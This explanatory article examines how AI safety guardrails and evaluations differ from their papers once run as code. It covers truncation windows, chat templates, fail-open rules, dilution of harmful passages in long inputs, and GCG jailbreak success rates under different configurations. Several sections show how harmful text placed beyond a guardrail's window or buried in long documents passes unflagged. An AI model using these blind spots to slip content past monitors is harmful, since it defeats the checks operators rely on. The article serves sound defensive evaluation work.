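# Gaps between published AI safety methods and their released code

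## What a safety method consists of once it is code

A guardrail is a separate program or model that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks or flags some of them. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, the two examples in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), sort text into categories such as self-harm and hate speech. A safety evaluation measures how a model responds, without blocking anything. Researchers send the model a fixed set of requests, many of them harmful, and a judge, which is another model or a rule, labels each response as harmful or not.

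Researchers often publish a safety method as both a paper and a code repository. A paper–code gap is a difference between the method described in the paper and what the released code does when run as supplied. Such gaps occur across computational research, where the usual problem is that nobody can reproduce the result. In safety work, they can also lead to bad decisions, because people act on the reported figures. An operator who reads that a guardrail catches 95 percent of harmful prompts may drop other checks, and a laboratory may release a model based on an evaluation whose code counted the wrong thing.

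### One name, four things

The name WildGuard can refer to a method in a 2024 paper from the Allen Institute for AI, or to the code and checkpoint (a set of model weights) that the institute released. It is also the name of a wrapper around that checkpoint in Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library. A company that installs the library and changes only one setting will probably call the result WildGuard too.

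Wrappers are useful because each guardrail has its own prompts and labels, as mozilla.ai points out in introducing *any-guardrail*, and a researcher comparing ten of them would otherwise have to learn ten conventions. But whoever writes a common interface has to make choices that differ from the original paper's or that the paper did not need to address. For example, according to mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard*, the wrapper accepts one request at a time, reduces the model's three answers (whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, whether the response is harmful) to a single valid-or-invalid verdict, and returns no numerical score.

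Published accuracy figures normally apply to the authors' checkpoint in the authors' set-up, while the accuracy users get depends on the configuration they run. For this reason, Mozilla.ai states in *Benchmarks & Model Cards* that two scores in its own tables are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test harness.

### The guardrail as a formula

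Most guardrails fit one line:

verdict(x) = unsafe if s(W(T(C(x)))) ≥ τ, and safe otherwise

The formula is read from the inside out. C first cleans the text x, for instance by removing invisible characters. T then applies the chat template, which is the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking in a conversation. T also runs the tokenizer, which turns the result into tokens, the units of text a language model reads, often words or parts of words. W truncates the sequence, dropping any tokens that don't fit in the window, which is the largest number of tokens the guardrail reads at once. The function s turns the remaining tokens into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The guardrail calls the text unsafe if the score is at or above the threshold τ.

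Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, document each of these steps for a small guardrail that screens Russian and English text. Their C does nothing, so the text goes in as it arrives. The template puts a fixed English policy in front of the conversation, labels every turn as the user's or the assistant's, and adds a closing line that names the turn to judge. W does nothing either: the supplied code never truncates, and the authors checked it up to 40,960 tokens and call its behaviour beyond that point unspecified. The model then gives raw scores, ℓ_safe and ℓ_unsafe, to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as candidates for the next token, and the code converts their difference into a probability:

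s = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_unsafe − ℓ_safe))

The threshold is 0.5, which amounts to picking the word with the larger raw score. ShieldGemma, a guardrail from Google, similarly scores the words "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a text violates a policy. The audit in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) also used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma's score.

When a step breaks, for example because a server times out or the code cannot parse the model's answer, the formula yields nothing and some other rule has to supply a verdict. A guardrail fails open if it lets a text through when the check on it breaks or does not run, and it fails closed if it blocks the text. Two wrappers in the same mozilla.ai library follow different rules. The WildGuard wrapper fails closed, returning "invalid" when it cannot find the verdict it needs. According to the page *Llama Guard*, the other wrapper counts a text as valid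 unless the model's output contains the word "unsafe", so a text would pass if the output were empty or garbled.

### A safety claim covers the whole chain

A published figure measures one combination of C, T, W, s and τ under one failure rule, not s alone, even though s is the part that people download and that has the method's name.

The combination is easy to break in HiveTraceGuard-Pro. The policy sits at the start of the model's input and the text to judge sits at the end, so Oblakov and colleagues warn against wrappers that switch on ordinary truncation. Cutting from the end would remove the text to judge and the line that points to it, while cutting from the start would remove the policy. In both cases, the weights would be unchanged and the code would still return "safe" or "unsafe". Similarly, if an operator supplies their own policy as a system message (the opening instruction in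 a conversation), the template silently drops it and the guardrail still uses its built-in policy.

Other changes do less damage, though nobody can tell in advance which ones. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same weights through two serving set-ups on 6,355 deliberately distorted Russian requests. One set-up wrongly flagged 475 of the 3,599 harmless requests and missed 354 of the 2,756 harmful ones; the other wrongly flagged 500 and missed 339. Few operators would care about a difference of that size in the totals, although Oblakov and colleagues add that disagreement on individual rows can be larger.

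In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) split the claim that a system has some property into two assertions: that somebody tested a configuration and found the property, and that later users who reach the system by the same name get that configuration. The second can be false even when the first is true. A configuration includes weights, system prompts, safety filters, inference settings, serving code and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis were writing about hosted services, where customers cannot inspect these components. In 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, they found no endpoint whose reported configuration stayed stable enough to serve as a reference. Someone who downloads a repository is better off because they can inspect every part of the configuration, although they have to do that work themselves.

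### Three types of gap

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a dataset of mismatches between papers and their code, sorts them into three types. In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes. In a paper omission, the code contains an important step that is missing from the paper. In a code omission, the paper contains a step that is missing from the code.

Some differences are obvious once someone compares the paper with the code. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which presents an automated reviewer for scientific papers, describes a catalyst paper that reports using the language model SciBERT to encode materials as vectors of 768 numbers. Three files in the repository load a different model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces vectors of 384 numbers, and SciBERT appears nowhere in the code. Someone who read only the paper could not have noticed this. Paper omissions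 are harder to find. The language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested missed this type most often, probably because a repository contains many details that nobody expects in a paper, and the reader has to decide which of them matter. The models found code omissions most easily because the paper names the step to look for.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych count only meaningful conflicts between the described method and the code. They exclude plain bugs, which they consider unrelated to the scientific description. They also exclude default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can restore the paper's values through a configuration file or a command-line option. This is sensible for their purpose, because they want to know whether the code can reproduce the reported method, and it still can if the user changes the defaults.

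A reader concerned with safety wants to know what the guardrail does on the machine where it runs. Suppose a paper reports results at a threshold of 0.3 and the repository ships with 0.5. Anyone who reads the paper closely can change the setting, but most people will run the default and block less than the paper reports. A bug that turns every time-out into a "safe" verdict also lets text through. Neither case is a scientific disagreement, but both should count as gaps. Including them makes the category broader and less tidy, which is acceptable as long as each case comes with a note on whether the code contradicts the paper, one of the two leaves something out, or the documentation states a limit that users overlook.

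*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents a guardrail called LeanGuard and discloses its limit of 512 input tokens in the abstract. The limit is a problem for operators who feed LeanGuard long documents, but it is not a fault in the paper or the code.

### Silent failure and the counting of errors

A silent failure, which software engineers have studied as a "silent bug", is a fault that produces a normal-looking result and no error message. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, reviewed 1,168 closed issue reports about Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one, a user trained a small model to 100 percent accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and got 50 percent. Newer software has silent bugs too. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, describe one in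 vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed, that reduced the accuracy of the model Gemma 3 by nearly 30 percent on one benchmark. No warning appeared, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

Such faults are hard to notice in a guardrail because most traffic is harmless and operators expect to see "safe" nearly all the time. A guardrail that has lost half its input therefore produces a log much like that of a working one. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that a wrong result, unlike a crash, is recognisable only to someone who knows what the right result would have been.

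Test sets with known labels supply that knowledge. A false positive is a harmless text that the guardrail flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it passes. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, or one minus the false-negative rate. None of these numbers is enough on its own. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows this with two trivial guardrails, one that blocks everything and so never misses a forbidden output, and one that passes everything and so never blocks a permitted one. Recall does not measure over-refusal, which is the refusing or blocking of harmless requests.

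For the model behind the guardrail, the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complied, according to a judge. The rate therefore depends on the judge. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) uses a guardrail model as the judge and reports the share of valid judgments that are "unsafe" or "controversial". Counting only valid judgments is also a failure rule, because it excludes judgments that the code cannot use. The paper cautions that its scores come from its own protocol, not from each benchmark's native evaluator. *UniSAFE* (2026) uses a much simpler judge, which detects refusals by searching the first 20 characters of an answer for phrases such as "i cannot". The list of phrases was manually checked to confirm that it covered the refusals seen so far. The formula for guardrails also fits this judge, with a window of 20 characters and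 a score of either 0 or 1.

### An invented case

Suppose a guardrail flags 950 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, none longer than 200 tokens, and the paper reports a recall of 95 percent. The guardrail has a 512-token window, and the released code drops everything after the first 512 tokens of an input. The model card that comes with the checkpoint states the limit. A company installs the guardrail in front of an assistant that summarises documents. The company's engineers try a few dozen short prompts, see roughly the published recall, and are satisfied.

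An employee then uploads a report of 3,000 tokens with a harmful passage near the end. C leaves the text unchanged and T tokenizes it. W keeps only the first 512 tokens, about a sixth of the document, which don't include the passage. s scores this harmless opening 0.03, below the threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail returns "safe". Every component has worked as its programmers intended. If harmful passages were equally likely to appear anywhere in documents of this length, recall would be at best about 0.95 × 512 / 3,000, or 16 percent, not counting harmful documents flagged because of a false alarm on the opening. The published 95 percent would still be correct for short prompts.

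In this example, the company overlooked a documented limit, but small changes to the story would alter the diagnosis. If the paper described a step that splits long texts into pieces and the repository lacked it, that would be a code omission. If the code truncated texts and the paper didn't mention it, that would be a paper omission. If the paper gave a window of 8,192 tokens and the code used 512, that would be a difference. The employee's document would get the same wrong verdict in every case, but who could have prevented it would change.

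The window in this story is that of Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a real guardrail against attempts to override a model's instructions. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a similar case with another guardrail, a toxicity classifier. Most inputs from one test set reached its 512-token limit, and it flagged none of them. The experiment could not isolate the effect of truncation, because a toxicity classifier may also have been the wrong tool for risky biology questions.

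### Why gaps arise

Most gaps can be explained without dishonesty. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that different people may write the paper and the code, that the paper may simplify the method to make it easier to read, and that changes to the code may never be added to the manuscript. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, add that conference page limits leave some details only in the code. They also say that researchers sometimes report results that depend on extra processing, such as averaging over several models, and then release code without it. They base this last claim on their own experience in computer vision rather than a count, but the incentive, a higher benchmark ranking, also exists in safety research.

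These causes all originate with the people who wrote the paper. Others come from software they may never have seen. *Prompt Guard 2*, mozilla.ai's page for its wrapper around Meta's guardrail, explains the labels, the score and the accepted inputs but doesn't mention the 512-token window or splitting. Someone who starts from that page instead of Meta's has no reason to suspect a limit. Programs that run models at high speed are another source, because their developers rewrite the model's internals and sometimes its configuration. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved silent errors in two such programs and attributed about a quarter to how the programs defined or configured a model, a category that includes wrong chat templates. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) reports 12 bugs in which the engine split text into the wrong tokens. In the formula, these are unannounced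 changes to T and s.

Hosting adds one more party, the provider. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that the same openly released model can reach customers with different context windows, safety wrappers and error behaviour depending on the provider. They work for the company that runs AI Ping, the service that supplied their data, and they do not test whether providers serve identical weights. In their sample, the context window and error handling varied between providers under the same model name. In a guardrail, these two settings are W and the failure rule.

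## Input length: truncation and splitting in guardrail models

W can discard more text than any other step in the formula. If a guardrail's programmers don't choose how to handle text longer than the window, a library's default applies. The code can keep the start of the text, keep the end, split the text into overlapping pieces and combine their scores, or stop with an error. For a 4,000-token text and a 512-token window, these choices have the following results.

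| What the code does | Passes through the model | Tokens read | What stays unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the start | 1 | 512 (12.8%) | Everything after token 512 |
| Keeps the end | 1 | 512 (12.8%) | Everything before token 3,489 |
| Splits, moving the window 256 tokens at a time | 15 | 4,000 (100%) | No token, but no pass covers more than 512 of them |
| Stops with an error | 0 | 0 | The whole text |

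With either kind of truncation, the guardrail processes about an eighth of the text but returns a verdict on all of it. Keeping the end makes sense in a chat, where the newest message comes last, but it deletes the policy in guardrails that put the policy first, such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro. An error makes the problem visible but leaves the guardrail without a verdict, so if the surrounding code fails open, the text goes through unchecked.

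Splitting covers every token. The pieces overlap because a boundary can cut a harmful sentence in half, leaving neither half suspicious enough to flag. With a window of 512 tokens that moves 256 at a time, any passage of up to 257 tokens lies entirely inside at least one window. Overlap doesn't help when the harm depends on two parts of a document that are far apart, because no single window contains both.

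### What splitting does to the verdict

In a 4,000-token text, the first window covers tokens 1 to 512. Covering the other 3,488 takes 14 more moves of 256 tokens, so the model makes 15 passes and processes about 7,600 tokens in total. The passes can run in parallel, as Meta recommends for Llama Prompt Guard 2, so a user may not wait much longer, but the operator still pays for the extra computation.

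The code then has to turn 15 scores into one. The usual rule takes the highest score, which amounts to flagging the text if any piece reaches the threshold. Each pass is then another chance of a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and errors on different pieces are independent, the probability of wrongly flagging a text of n pieces is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 15, the chance of at least one false positive across the whole text is 14 percent if errors are independent across passes. To bring that back to 1 percent, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.07 percent per pass, which normally means raising the threshold and missing more harmful content.

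Errors on different windows are not independent, because neighbouring windows share half their tokens and all of them come from the same document. If the false-positive rate for each pass is 1 percent, the rate for the whole document could be anywhere from 1 percent, if the errors all fall on the same documents, to 15 percent, if no document has more than one. The 1 percent is itself doubtful, because researchers usually measure it on complete short prompts, whereas a window can begin and end mid-sentence. A false-positive rate published for short texts is therefore a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

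Other ways of combining scores reduce false alarms but miss more harmful text. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one window contains a harmful passage and scores 0.95, while the other 14 score 0.03 each. The guardrail would flag the text if it used the maximum score, 0.95, but pass it if it used the average, 0.09. The average of the two highest scores is 0.49, just below the threshold, although with overlapping windows the passage would often appear in two of them and raise this average.

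### Window limits in widely used guardrails

Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a 512-token window, and Meta leaves developers to split longer inputs themselves. In its documentation, Meta gives an example that scores two short strings with a helper function, without explaining what the function does with a longer string. Developers have handled splitting in different ways.

F5's *Prompt Guard*, which documents a component of the company's AI Gateway, describes splitting input into overlapping chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, with 512 as the default. F5 warns that smaller chunks may miss important context. The wrapper in DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* accepts text of any length and uses the highest score among the pieces. DragonHPC describes this behaviour for only two functions in the file, so it may not apply to the others. Meta's documentation states the model's input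 limit, but mozilla.ai's page for its wrapper does not.

LlamaFirewall is Meta's framework for combining several security scanners around an AI agent. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, developers can attach these scanners, including Prompt Guard 2, at stages from raw input to final output. Because Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, how much of a long web page it scans depends on whether LlamaFirewall's code splits the page before calling the model. An operator can check this by scoring a long document whole and then in pieces. If one piece gets a high score and the whole document doesn't, the code is either dropping text or averaging the scores of the pieces.

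The evidence on LLM Guard, a toolkit from the company Protect AI, is weaker. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reports that one of Protect AI's detectors misses long inputs. A reply gives one reason as the limited context length of BERT models, small language models often used as classifiers. This single report about a detector doesn't establish how the toolkit itself prepares text. If the toolkit does have such a limit, anyone still running it would have to find and fix the problem themselves, because according to Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, the repository and its models are no longer maintained and the last release was in May 2025.

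NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around a language model. In June 2026 a contributor proposed a change to its code because, by the contributor's account, the toolkit sent a truncated version without warning when a prompt exceeded the model's context window. nac7 (2026), in *feat*, gives the example of a 50,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token window, where 46,000 tokens are lost. If the call to the model is itself a safety check, it would cover only the remaining text. The proposal adds an error for any prompt above 90 percent of the window. It estimates the number of tokens from the number of characters instead of running the tokenizer, and assumes a window of 4,096 tokens for any unrecognised model. The error is off by default to avoid breaking existing installations, so even if NVIDIA accepted the change, most operators would see no difference until they switched it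 on.

Two other checks in NeMo Guardrails look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to override a model's safety training. Both use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. According to NVIDIA's documentation, one check tests the perplexity of the beginning and end of the input, so it does not cover the middle of a long text. The other divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It therefore tends to flag long harmless documents, whereas truncation tends to let long harmful ones through. NVIDIA reports a median score of 2.40 for harmless texts and an average of 89.79 for jailbreaks. A threshold of 89.79 catches 31 percent of the jailbreaks, and at that threshold the median harmless text would be flagged if it were about 37 times as long with the same perplexity.

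### The audit of kNNGuard

An input limit is harder to notice in one component of a guardrail that has several than in a single classifier, whose window an operator can look up. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) presents a guardrail that needs no training. It classifies each new prompt by its nearest neighbours in a bank of labelled examples, 50 allowed and 50 rejected. Mindgard, which developed the method with Lancaster University, reports in its own summary, *kNNGuard* (2026), that the method had the highest average F1 score among the guardrails tested, 87.4 percent. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

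kNNGuard makes the comparison twice. In the first branch, an ordinary language model reads the prompt, and the code takes the hidden state of the last token, meaning the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, at nine layers. At each layer the code finds the 13 nearest examples in the bank and computes

score = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance to example i, and yᵢ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. Closer examples therefore count for more. A weighted average over the nine layers gives the score of this branch. The second branch does the same with a single vector from a small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which reads only the first 256 tokens.

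The code then combines the two branches' scores according to how far each is from 0.5. If one is further away by more than 0.1, the code uses that score alone; otherwise it blends the two. Suppose the language model gives a long document a score of 0.60, while the encoder processes only the harmless opening and gives it 0.10. The encoder's score is 0.40 from the midpoint and the language model's is only 0.10 from it, so the final score is the encoder's 0.10, even though the encoder processed less of the document.

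Neither the abstract by Abdelfattah and colleagues nor Mindgard's longer summary mentions a limit on input length. Mindgard's summary does mention prompt injections hidden in documents, tickets and emails, many of which are longer than 256 tokens. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) writes that the design "implicitly assumes" short inputs. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original paper never states the limit. The gap is a paper omission unless the limit appears in the paper's 17 pages, in which case it is a documented limit that is easy to overlook. Nothing suggests that the code contradicts the paper, since the limit comes with the encoder.

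Ronchetti rebuilt the guardrail from the settings in the paper and tested it with two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, on two datasets. Aegis 2.0 contains harmful and harmless prompts. Each HaluBench item consists of a passage, a question and an answer, and the guardrail has to detect answers that the passage doesn't support. Ronchetti kept the test items separate from the examples in the bank and sorted them into short (up to 256 tokens), medium (257 to 1,000) and long (over 1,000, the longest 6,459), with roughly 250 to 300 in each group. Ronchetti measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item that should be rejected scores higher than a randomly chosen item that should be allowed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

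On Aegis 2.0, the average AUROC of the language-model branch fell from 0.742 on short texts to 0.554 on long ones. The combined score fell much less, from 0.778 to 0.721. On HaluBench, both the branch and the combined score fell from 0.994 to about 0.556.

Truncation alone does not explain the encoder's near-chance AUROC on HaluBench, which was 0.51 to 0.52 even on short items that fit within its 256-token limit. The question and answer come after the passage, and both fall entirely beyond the limit in 61 to 66 percent of medium items, depending on the language model, and in every long one. Ronchetti concludes that a single vector per text is too coarse to show whether an answer follows from a passage. On Aegis 2.0, truncation did little damage because the long prompts were harmful throughout. The first, middle and last pieces of 256 tokens were almost equally informative, so reading only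 the first was enough. Aegis 2.0 doesn't test the much harder case of a long report with one harmful paragraph.

Most of the performance loss came from the branch that processes the full input. Hidden states change systematically as texts get longer, so a long prompt is far from every example in a bank of short ones. With Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity between allowed test items and the average allowed example in the bank was 0.84 for short HaluBench items and 0.26 for long ones. Ronchetti's remaining explanation is that the last token's vector has to summarise thousands of tokens, so it holds less information about any single statement.

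Ronchetti tried several repairs that involved no training. The first mixes short and long examples in the bank, and the second keeps a separate bank for texts over 256 tokens. The third adds an encoder that reads up to 32,768 tokens, and the last also scores the text at every 256th token and averages the two highest results. The table gives the average AUROC on long texts.

| Configuration | Aegis 2.0, language model | Aegis 2.0, combined | HaluBench, language model | HaluBench, combined |
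|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 0.721 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Separate banks | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.607 | 0.515 |
| Separate banks, long-text encoder | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.522 |
| The same, scored every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.484 |

The version with the best combined result on Aegis 2.0 still truncated input at 256 tokens. Replacing the encoder removed the truncation but lowered the score, because the new encoder compressed up to 6,459 tokens into one vector. Someone who audited only the code would probably have removed the 256-token limit and made the guardrail slightly worse on these texts.

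Ronchetti recommends separate banks as the default. They take no extra time and leave results on short prompts unchanged, whereas the mixed bank lowered the combined score on short Aegis 2.0 prompts from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma. On medium HaluBench items, however, separate banks reduced the language-model branch's score from 0.710 to 0.649, while the mixed bank raised it to 0.853. The short HaluBench bank came entirely from one source dataset and the long bank from two others, so the subject matter may have changed along with the length.

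### Missing harm in text the model has read

A larger context window solves truncation, but not the problem in *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), where guardrails receive the whole text and still miss the harmful part. Chen and colleagues took short labelled texts ("needles") from 17 public benchmarks and surrounded them with harmless Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Because a word is often more than one token, the longest inputs exceed 32,768 tokens. The researchers tested 13 guardrail models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, which gave 15 sets of results.

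Average recall on harmful needles fell by 50 percentage points, about two thirds of its starting value, between the shortest and longest inputs. The models differed widely, as this selection shows.

| Recall on harmful needles (%) | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
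| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |

The share of harmless texts that the guardrails passed fell by only 1.3 points on average. At the longest length, ShieldGemma passed every text, harmful or not. WildGuard's collapse has a second cause, which is that the code could not parse 40 percent of its outputs at that length, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer.

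To test whether length itself lowered recall, Chen and colleagues built a control set in which they repeated the harmful needle until it filled the whole input. Recall fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent on this set, compared with 76.0 to 25.1 percent when harmless text filled the space. If length were the main problem, the two drops should have been similar. They conclude that most of the loss comes from dilution, meaning that the harmful part makes up a smaller share of the text. However, repeating the needle also gives the guardrail many chances to detect it, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

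Evidence from inside the models supports the same explanation. In six of the guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the verdict. As harmless text was added, attention to the needle fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value, and the gap between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. They then hid parts of long inputs from the models. Recall rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent when only the needle was visible, but fell to 24.0 percent when an equal amount of harmless text was visible instead. Removing the text that competed with the needle therefore helped, while shortening the input was not enough by itself.

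Truncation and dilution affect recall differently. When code keeps only the start of an input, recall depends on where the harmful passage is and drops abruptly at the edge of the window. Under dilution, recall declines gradually as the surrounding text grows, even for passages well inside the window. The two can also occur together. Chen and colleagues found relatively high recall for needles at the very end of prompts of up to 16,384 words, which would be impossible if the code had cut off the end. At 32,768 words, recall for those needles dropped from 55 to 31 percent, possibly because some models had reached their window limits. Chen and colleagues list such limits among the possible causes of the loss that dilution doesn't explain.

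Dilution, like truncation, means that the published recall does not apply to the long documents an operator feeds in. It is not strictly a paper–code gap, because the code can do exactly what the paper describes. Nobody would therefore find it by reading the repository.

### What splitting recovers, and its cost

Splitting also counteracts dilution, since a harmful passage takes up more of a short piece than of a long document. Chen and colleagues tested a version without overlap, which flags a text if the guardrail flags any piece. They took the piece size from a lookup table, based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a response, and left some texts whole. On held-out texts from their own benchmark, the average F1 of six guardrails rose from 64.9 to 82.0 percent. The guardrails processed about 1.4 times as many tokens as without splitting on the shortest texts and 2.9 times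 as many on the longest.

The average false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9 to 29.4 percent. An alternative that needs less compute sharpens the attention of selected parts of the model and leaves the text whole. It reached an F1 of 76.4 percent with a false-positive rate of 21.9 percent. It requires access to the model's internals, so it works only for guardrails with downloadable weights.

Chen and colleagues also measured how false alarms grow with the number of pieces when piece size is fixed. With pieces of 512 words, the rate was 14.2 percent for texts that fit in one piece and 34.9 percent for texts of 64 pieces. Pieces of 64 words did much worse, reaching 75.5 percent at 512 pieces. If every piece had an independent 14.2 percent chance of a false alarm, nearly every text of 64 pieces would trigger one, so the simple formula overstates the growth here. The growth was slower partly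 because the added text was unusually safe. Before building the benchmark, Chen and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guardrails flagged. Even so, the rise to 34.9 percent is consistent with a false-positive rate of about 0.4 percent for each added piece. Unfiltered text, such as customer emails or medical records, would probably cause more false alarms.

A guardrail model with a low false-positive rate on short prompts can still wrongly flag many long texts when it screens them in pieces. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports average false-positive rates of 4.3 percent and 3.5 percent for the smaller and larger of Astroware AI's two open prompt-screening models. Five of its seven benchmarks include harmless prompts, and the average prompt length in those five ranges from 28 to 131 words by Chen and colleagues' count. If an operator split the 4,000-token text into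 15 passes and errors were independent, the smaller model would wrongly flag 48 percent of such texts and the larger 41 percent. Correlated errors would lower both figures, but measuring by how much would require a test on long harmless documents.

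## Tokenizers, chat templates and text cleaning

A text that fits in the window can still reach the model in the wrong form because of C and T, the two steps of the formula that come before truncation. Two programmers can follow the same paper and load the same checkpoint, yet send the model different tokens for the same conversation.

### From a conversation to tokens

Suppose a user writes "Hi there!", an assistant answers "Nice to meet you!", and the user writes "Can I ask a question?" A program stores this as a list of three messages, each with a role and a text. But a language model only continues a single sequence of tokens, so the chat template first joins the three messages into one string.

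In one common format, the template puts a special token and the word "user" before the first message and another special token after it, then treats the other two messages the same way. It then opens an empty assistant turn for the model to fill. If the code omits this turn, the model may continue the user's message, according to *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for its Transformers library. Some templates also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. The Qwen3 example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* starts the assistant's turn with an empty reasoning block.

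The tokenizer then replaces the string with numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "question" at the start of a line and "question" after a space are different tokens. Tokenizers also merge neighbouring characters into longer units, so the tokens for a piece of text can depend on the text around it. Code that tokenizes "news" and "paper" separately gets two tokens, but "newspaper" may be a single token.

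During training, a chat model learns one format for marking messages. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but one marks the user's messages with instruction tags and the other with role markers. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), which announced that templates would be stored with tokenizers, calls a wrong format a "silent error" because no error message appears. Until then, the company's library had applied one built-in format to every checkpoint in the LLaMA family. The announcement's sample of a plain "User:" format has no space before the colon, but its template code for that format adds one.

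The table lists some places where two reasonable programs can differ.

| Detail | One program sends | Another sends |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | One | Two, because the template and the tokenizer each add one |
| Spaces and line breaks | Those in the training format | One more or one fewer beside a marker |
| System message | The developer's recommended text | Nothing |
| Assistant turn | A marker that opens the answer | Nothing after the user's message |
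| Date | The date of the original test | Today's date |
| Padding | None, because each prompt runs alone | Filler tokens that make all prompts in a batch equally long |

Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same code can send different tokens next month. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing models against attacks, deals with this by storing every token ID the model receives. Number format is another source of variation. It doesn't affect the tokens, but it changes the calculation because 8-bit weights are rounded more coarsely than 16-bit ones.

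Papers often leave out the chat template. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) examined eight open models and found that the papers for four described the template and the uploads for five included one. Only Llama 3 and ChatGLM had both. Llama 2, Mistral and Guanaco had a template only in the upload, Vicuna and Falcon had a description only in the paper, and one model had neither.

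A stored chat template has no effect if the program running the model doesn't apply it. The evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness applies the template when the user sets an option. According to its *Chat Templates* documentation, that option also removes the default space between question and answer, so runs with and without the option differ in two ways. In *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?*, a vLLM user reports editing the template file in the model's local folder and seeing no change. Someone replied that vLLM uses a custom template only if the operator names it when starting the server.

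### Six versions of the same test

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how much such details matter. They ran GCG, an automated attack, against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The researchers used the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and gave the attack 250 steps on each. A judge read the model's response at every step, and the attack succeeded on a request if any of those responses was judged harmful.

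| Template | Token filter | Number format | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | From the nanoGCG code | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe all six as honest attempts a researcher might make. A paper that reports only "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG, HarmBench" could therefore contain any of these numbers, and because the paper omits the configuration, readers couldn't tell which one produced its result.

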